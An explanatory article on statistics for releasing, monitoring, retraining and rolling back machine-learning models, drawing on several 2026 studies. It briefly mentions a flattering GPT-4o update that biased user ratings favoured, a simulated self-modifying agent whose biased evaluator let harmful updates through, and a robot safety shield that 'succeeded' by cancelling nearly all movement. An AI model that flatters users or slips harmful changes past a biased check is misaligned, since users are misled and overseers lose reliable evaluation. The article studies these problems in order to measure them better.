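A canary release shows how people react, but it exposes some of them to the new version. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day, randomly sends 1% of them to the new version and can grade every answer. The old version's score is then almost exact, which roughly halves the number of answers needed from the new one. The canary would still take about two days to detect the 2-point fall and about two weeks to detect the 0.8% fault. A larger share would give a result sooner but expose more people each day.

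### Checking every day

Developers watch their models continuously, and this creates a problem for ordinary statistics. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance each time someone runs it. If nothing is wrong and a developer runs 30 independent daily checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

If the developer adds each day's data to a running total and tests the total, successive checks share data and the figure is lower, but still more than a quarter.

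One remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks. With 30 checks planned, each gets 0.17%, and detecting a given fault in a single check takes about twice as many answers. If the checks have no planned end, the developer can give check number j a share proportional to 1 ÷ j², a schedule that Lonkar uses for an endless series of proposed updates. The first check gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the thirtieth 0.003%. The total never exceeds 5%, but later checks need far stronger evidence.

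Sequential tests deal with the problem more efficiently because the evidence they accumulate stays valid however often someone looks. A simple one keeps a score based on disagreements between the old and new versions. The score starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the old version is right, and halves whenever only the new version is right. Requests on which the versions agree don't change it.

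If the versions are equally good, both kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. So if the developer raises the alarm only when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even over years of constant checking.

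In the example above, the old version wins three out of four disagreements, so the alarm would sound after about 25 disagreements on average, or roughly 600 requests. But those multipliers suit a fault of that size. If the old version won only 60% of disagreements, the score would tend to shrink and the alarm would probably never sound. The developer has to decide in advance how small a fault is worth detecting, and choose multipliers closer to 1 for smaller faults.

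The score can also be used in the rule for rolling back, because it measures how much more likely the results are if the suspected fault is present than if there is no fault. A score of 20 raises p from 0.10 to 0.69, which is far above the threshold for rolling back when L is 10 but slightly below it when L is 1. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor trigger for a rollback, because whether a given result justifies one depends on L.

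An average score can also hide one catastrophic answer among thousands of good ones, so Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for rare disasters.

### When to retrain

Rolling back can't undo drift, so a developer may have to retrain the model instead. Drift detectors monitor a stream of results for changes. A widely used one, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and signals a change when the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain. ADWIN can't identify the cause. A broken sensor can produce the same signal as a real change in the world, and retraining on the sensor's readings would teach the model errors.

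If the drift is real, retraining is worthwhile when the errors it prevents outweigh its cost:

retrain if accuracy regained × answers until the next change > cost of retraining, counted in errors

A model that regained 2 percentage points of accuracy would avoid 20,000 errors over a million answers. The accuracy regained is the hardest quantity to estimate. A developer can measure how much accuracy the deployed model has lost, but a retrained model may recover only part of it.

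Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a fuller set of rules. Their system retrains only if a detector has signalled a change, the correct answers have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training data, and the current model has lost a set amount of accuracy. If there are signs of trouble but these conditions aren't all met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

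A retrained model then goes through a canary release. It handles 20% of requests until 300 of its answers have been checked, then all requests until another 600 have been checked, while the old model runs silently. The system restores the old model if the new one falls too far behind it, does worse than always guessing the commonest answer, or has been receiving corrupted data. Even a model that passes must win enough of the disagreements with the old one:

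(new model's wins − old model's wins) ÷ √(total disagreements) ≥ 1

If the new model wins 24 times and loses 16, the figure is 8 ÷ √40, or 1.26, so the new model stays. This standard is lenient, because a new model that is only as good as the old one would meet it about 16% of the time.

Sadeghian and colleagues ran the system on 13 streams of data about subjects such as electricity, weather, flights and forest cover. Eight were real and five were real streams with artificial drift or corruption added. They counted correct predictions, then subtracted the cost of every retraining, alert and rollback. The six rival policies were:

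- never responding
- retraining on a fixed schedule
- retraining whenever a detector signalled a change
- the same, but with a canary release
- sending alerts without ever changing the model
- retraining only when the expected gain exceeded the cost

No policy was best in every case. When retraining cost as much as a single error, retraining on schedule or at every signal had the best or joint-best average score on 11 of the 13 streams. The policy that weighed the expected gain against the cost came first on the other two, both based on the forest-cover data. It is unsurprising that frequent retraining did well, because the cost of one error is tiny in a stream of 18,000 to a million predictions.

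The full system did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, there was a range of costs within which it beat never responding, scheduled retraining and detector-triggered retraining in every comparison:

| Data stream | Cost of one retraining, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption followed by a sudden change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
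| Electricity, with a sudden change added | 237 to 961 |

Frequent retraining was better below these ranges, and doing nothing was better above them. The cost-aware policy was harder to beat. When each retraining was counted as 1,000 errors, the full system beat this policy on five streams and clearly lost to it on seven.

The strongest result against rollback came when Sadeghian and colleagues removed the canary release and the rollbacks that depended on it. When each retraining counted the same as one error, this change improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, worsened it on one and left it unchanged on the other. On the forest-cover data, the simplified system retrained 99 times instead of about 61 and got about 2.5% more of the predictions right.

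The canary seems to have rejected many models that would have helped, each time leaving an outdated model in place. Drift makes the old version a poor fallback. The result also depends on the setting, where retraining was nearly free and every error did the same small harm. If a bad update could injure someone, L would be much larger and a canary would be easier to justify.

The results also depended on how quickly conditions changed. The system needs about 6,400 predictions to notice a change, collect correct answers, retrain and complete the canary release. Changes were clearly further apart than that on three streams. The system beat detector-triggered retraining on two of them when retraining took few resources, and on the third once it took many. It did worse on most streams where conditions changed faster. But one of the wins became a loss with a different learning algorithm, so the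 pattern is suggestive at best.

Rollback failed even in a test designed to show its value. Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted flight data too subtly for the system's filter to catch, expecting the system to roll back models trained on the bad data. Rollbacks followed the corruption in 22 of 30 runs, yet out of about 539,000 predictions, the system got about 26,000 fewer right than plain detector-triggered retraining did. One reason was that its restrictive conditions let it retrain on about 30% fewer examples.

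That caution prevented unnecessary retraining. Before the first artificial change in each of the five altered streams, the system retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the detector-triggered policy. On a stream of poker hands with no drift, it never retrained, while the fixed schedule retrained 379 times.

All of these were small models that sorted rows of data into categories. The cost ranges don't apply directly to large language models, because retraining one costs far more, but a popular one also answers far more requests.

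### Checking before release or rolling back afterwards

A developer can stop a bad version before release or remove it once its results disappoint. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared these approaches on a simulated two-armed robot putting a peg in a hole. The robot's software kept retraining its skills. At three points in each of four runs, the researchers damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights, for 12 faults in all.

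One policy released every version. A second tested each new version and the current one on 30 fresh attempts, and released the new one only if its average score was within 10% of the current one's. The third released everything but restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below its recent level.

The check before release stopped all 12 faults, but this was nearly guaranteed because Qin and colleagues had made the faults large enough to exceed the 10% limit comfortably. The check also refused 22.5% of the versions that nobody had damaged, which is a more informative result. Some of those versions may have been worse anyway, since ordinary retraining can go wrong. The refusal rate was 0% in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two, so the average is a poor guide to what any one developer should expect.

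The rollback rule caught nine of the 12 faults and triggered no unnecessary rollbacks. It caught every fault in three runs and none in the fourth, where performance fell by 6% to 13%, within the 15% drop the rule allows. In a follow-up test with milder damage, the rule missed every fault that reduced performance by less than 15%, as its design implies.

Rolling back did not clearly speed up recovery either, and further training mostly repaired the damage without it. Performance returned to normal after an average of about 0.9 further rounds of training, both under the rollback rule and when the researchers released every version without rolling back. The average for the runs without rollback leaves out one of their 12 faults, which did not recover within the period measured.

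Both protective rules can miss a slow decline because they compare each version with recent ones. If five updates in a row each lost 10%, every one could pass the check before release, and performance would fall to 59% of its starting level. Lonkar proposes comparing every update with a fixed reference version as well as the current one. If the developer later replaces the reference, the developer tests the new reference against the old one and adds any loss allowed to a running total.

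### Answers that an update loses

An update that improves a model's average performance can still make it worse for some users. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. It covers five updates to freely downloadable models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two tests each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

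Qwen2.5 scored 8.2 percentage points higher than Qwen2 on a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. It correctly answered about 520 questions that Qwen2 had got wrong, but it missed 274 of the 999 that Qwen2 had answered correctly. Across all the updates and tests, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen2 was right on only a third of the multiple-choice questions, and the losses there were concentrated among answers the old model had little confidence in. This is regression to the mean again, at the level of single questions. Low confidence explained less about the losses in mathematics and programming, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them.

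These losses complicate the rule for rolling back, because G and L differ between users. Someone whose task stopped working after an update has a real complaint, even if the update helped most people. But restoring the old version for everyone would cause a net loss. Sending only the risky requests to the old model would be a more precise remedy.

Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the questions in three tests. They picked the riskiest questions by measuring how differently the two models rated the same answer. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one test, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third, a gain of three out of 164 programming problems. They chose the warning signal after seeing the results, and no single signal worked across all tasks and updates. For now, a user who knows which tasks broke can probably do better by choosing the old model for those tasks, if the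 developer still offers it.

Retraining a model to fix known failures can also make it fail on questions it used to answer correctly. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe an automated retraining system built by their company, Fastino Labs. On their own benchmark of artificial usage records with errors mixed in, simple retraining reduced performance by up to 43 points, while their system maintained or improved it in all seven scenarios. The system includes some of the original training data when retraining, and rejects a retrained model if it fails more than two questions from a set the old model answered correctly.

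That limit may suit a small model with one narrow job, but it would block most general updates. Every update that Sheng and Lu studied lost at least ten correct answers on every test, even those that raised accuracy substantially. The limit also becomes stricter as questions are added. A model that loses 1% of its correct answers would pass about 68% of the time with 200 questions, but only about 0.3% of the time with 1,000.

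Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number because even one recurring failure deserves investigation. For a general model, it would make more sense to investigate the lost answers and block the release only if they matter.

### When the measure itself is biased

All of these rules assume that the developer is measuring the right thing. A measured difference between two versions has three parts:

measured difference = true difference + bias + random error

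Collecting more data reduces random error but not bias, such as the bias in the user ratings that favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

Lonkar demonstrated this in a simulation of an AI agent that proposes changes to itself. Each run contained ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. On a scale from −1 to 1, good updates raised the true score by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. The system accepted an update if it was confident that the score would improve by at least 0.05.

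When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, harmful updates appeared to improve the score by 0.15. The system accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, and increasing the observations per update from 5,000 to 20,000 or 80,000 did not change that number. The three exceptions were probably runs that contained no harmful updates. With ten updates per run, that happens by chance once in 1,024 runs, or about three times in 3,000.

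Lonkar proposes calibrating the evaluator. The developer checks it against a more trustworthy judge, such as careful human graders, on a separate sample, then subtracts the bias found, with a margin for uncertainty. With calibration, the system accepted no harmful updates in the 3,000 runs, but it missed some good ones when data were scarce. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates, depending on the bias. With 20,000, it accepted all of them.

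Calibration can require the trusted judge to grade thousands of answers for each update. Lonkar's conservative formula requires about 68,000 calibration observations, on top of 17,000 ordinary ones, to be reasonably sure of accepting a first update that beats the required standard by 0.1. A developer using less conservative statistics could manage with fewer. The simulation involved no real AI system, so it shows how bias defeats a test but not how common such bias is.

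Qin and colleagues found that they had judged their robots' safety shield too narrowly, by how many rule violations it prevented. The shield prevented at least 98% of violations on five of six tasks, but it did so mostly by cancelling the robots' movements, and no robot completed a task with it on. Without the shield, only one robot had any success, completing its task 2% of the time. Counting completed tasks as well as violations would have revealed the problem at once, while running more trials with the same measure would have kept making the shield look successful.

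The calibration sample also has to resemble the cases the developer relies on. In another simulation, Lonkar let the evaluator overrate updates by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. The system then accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 runs, even though each sample had 100,000 observations. A company that checks its automatic grader on short factual questions could make the same mistake if most of its users have long personal conversations.
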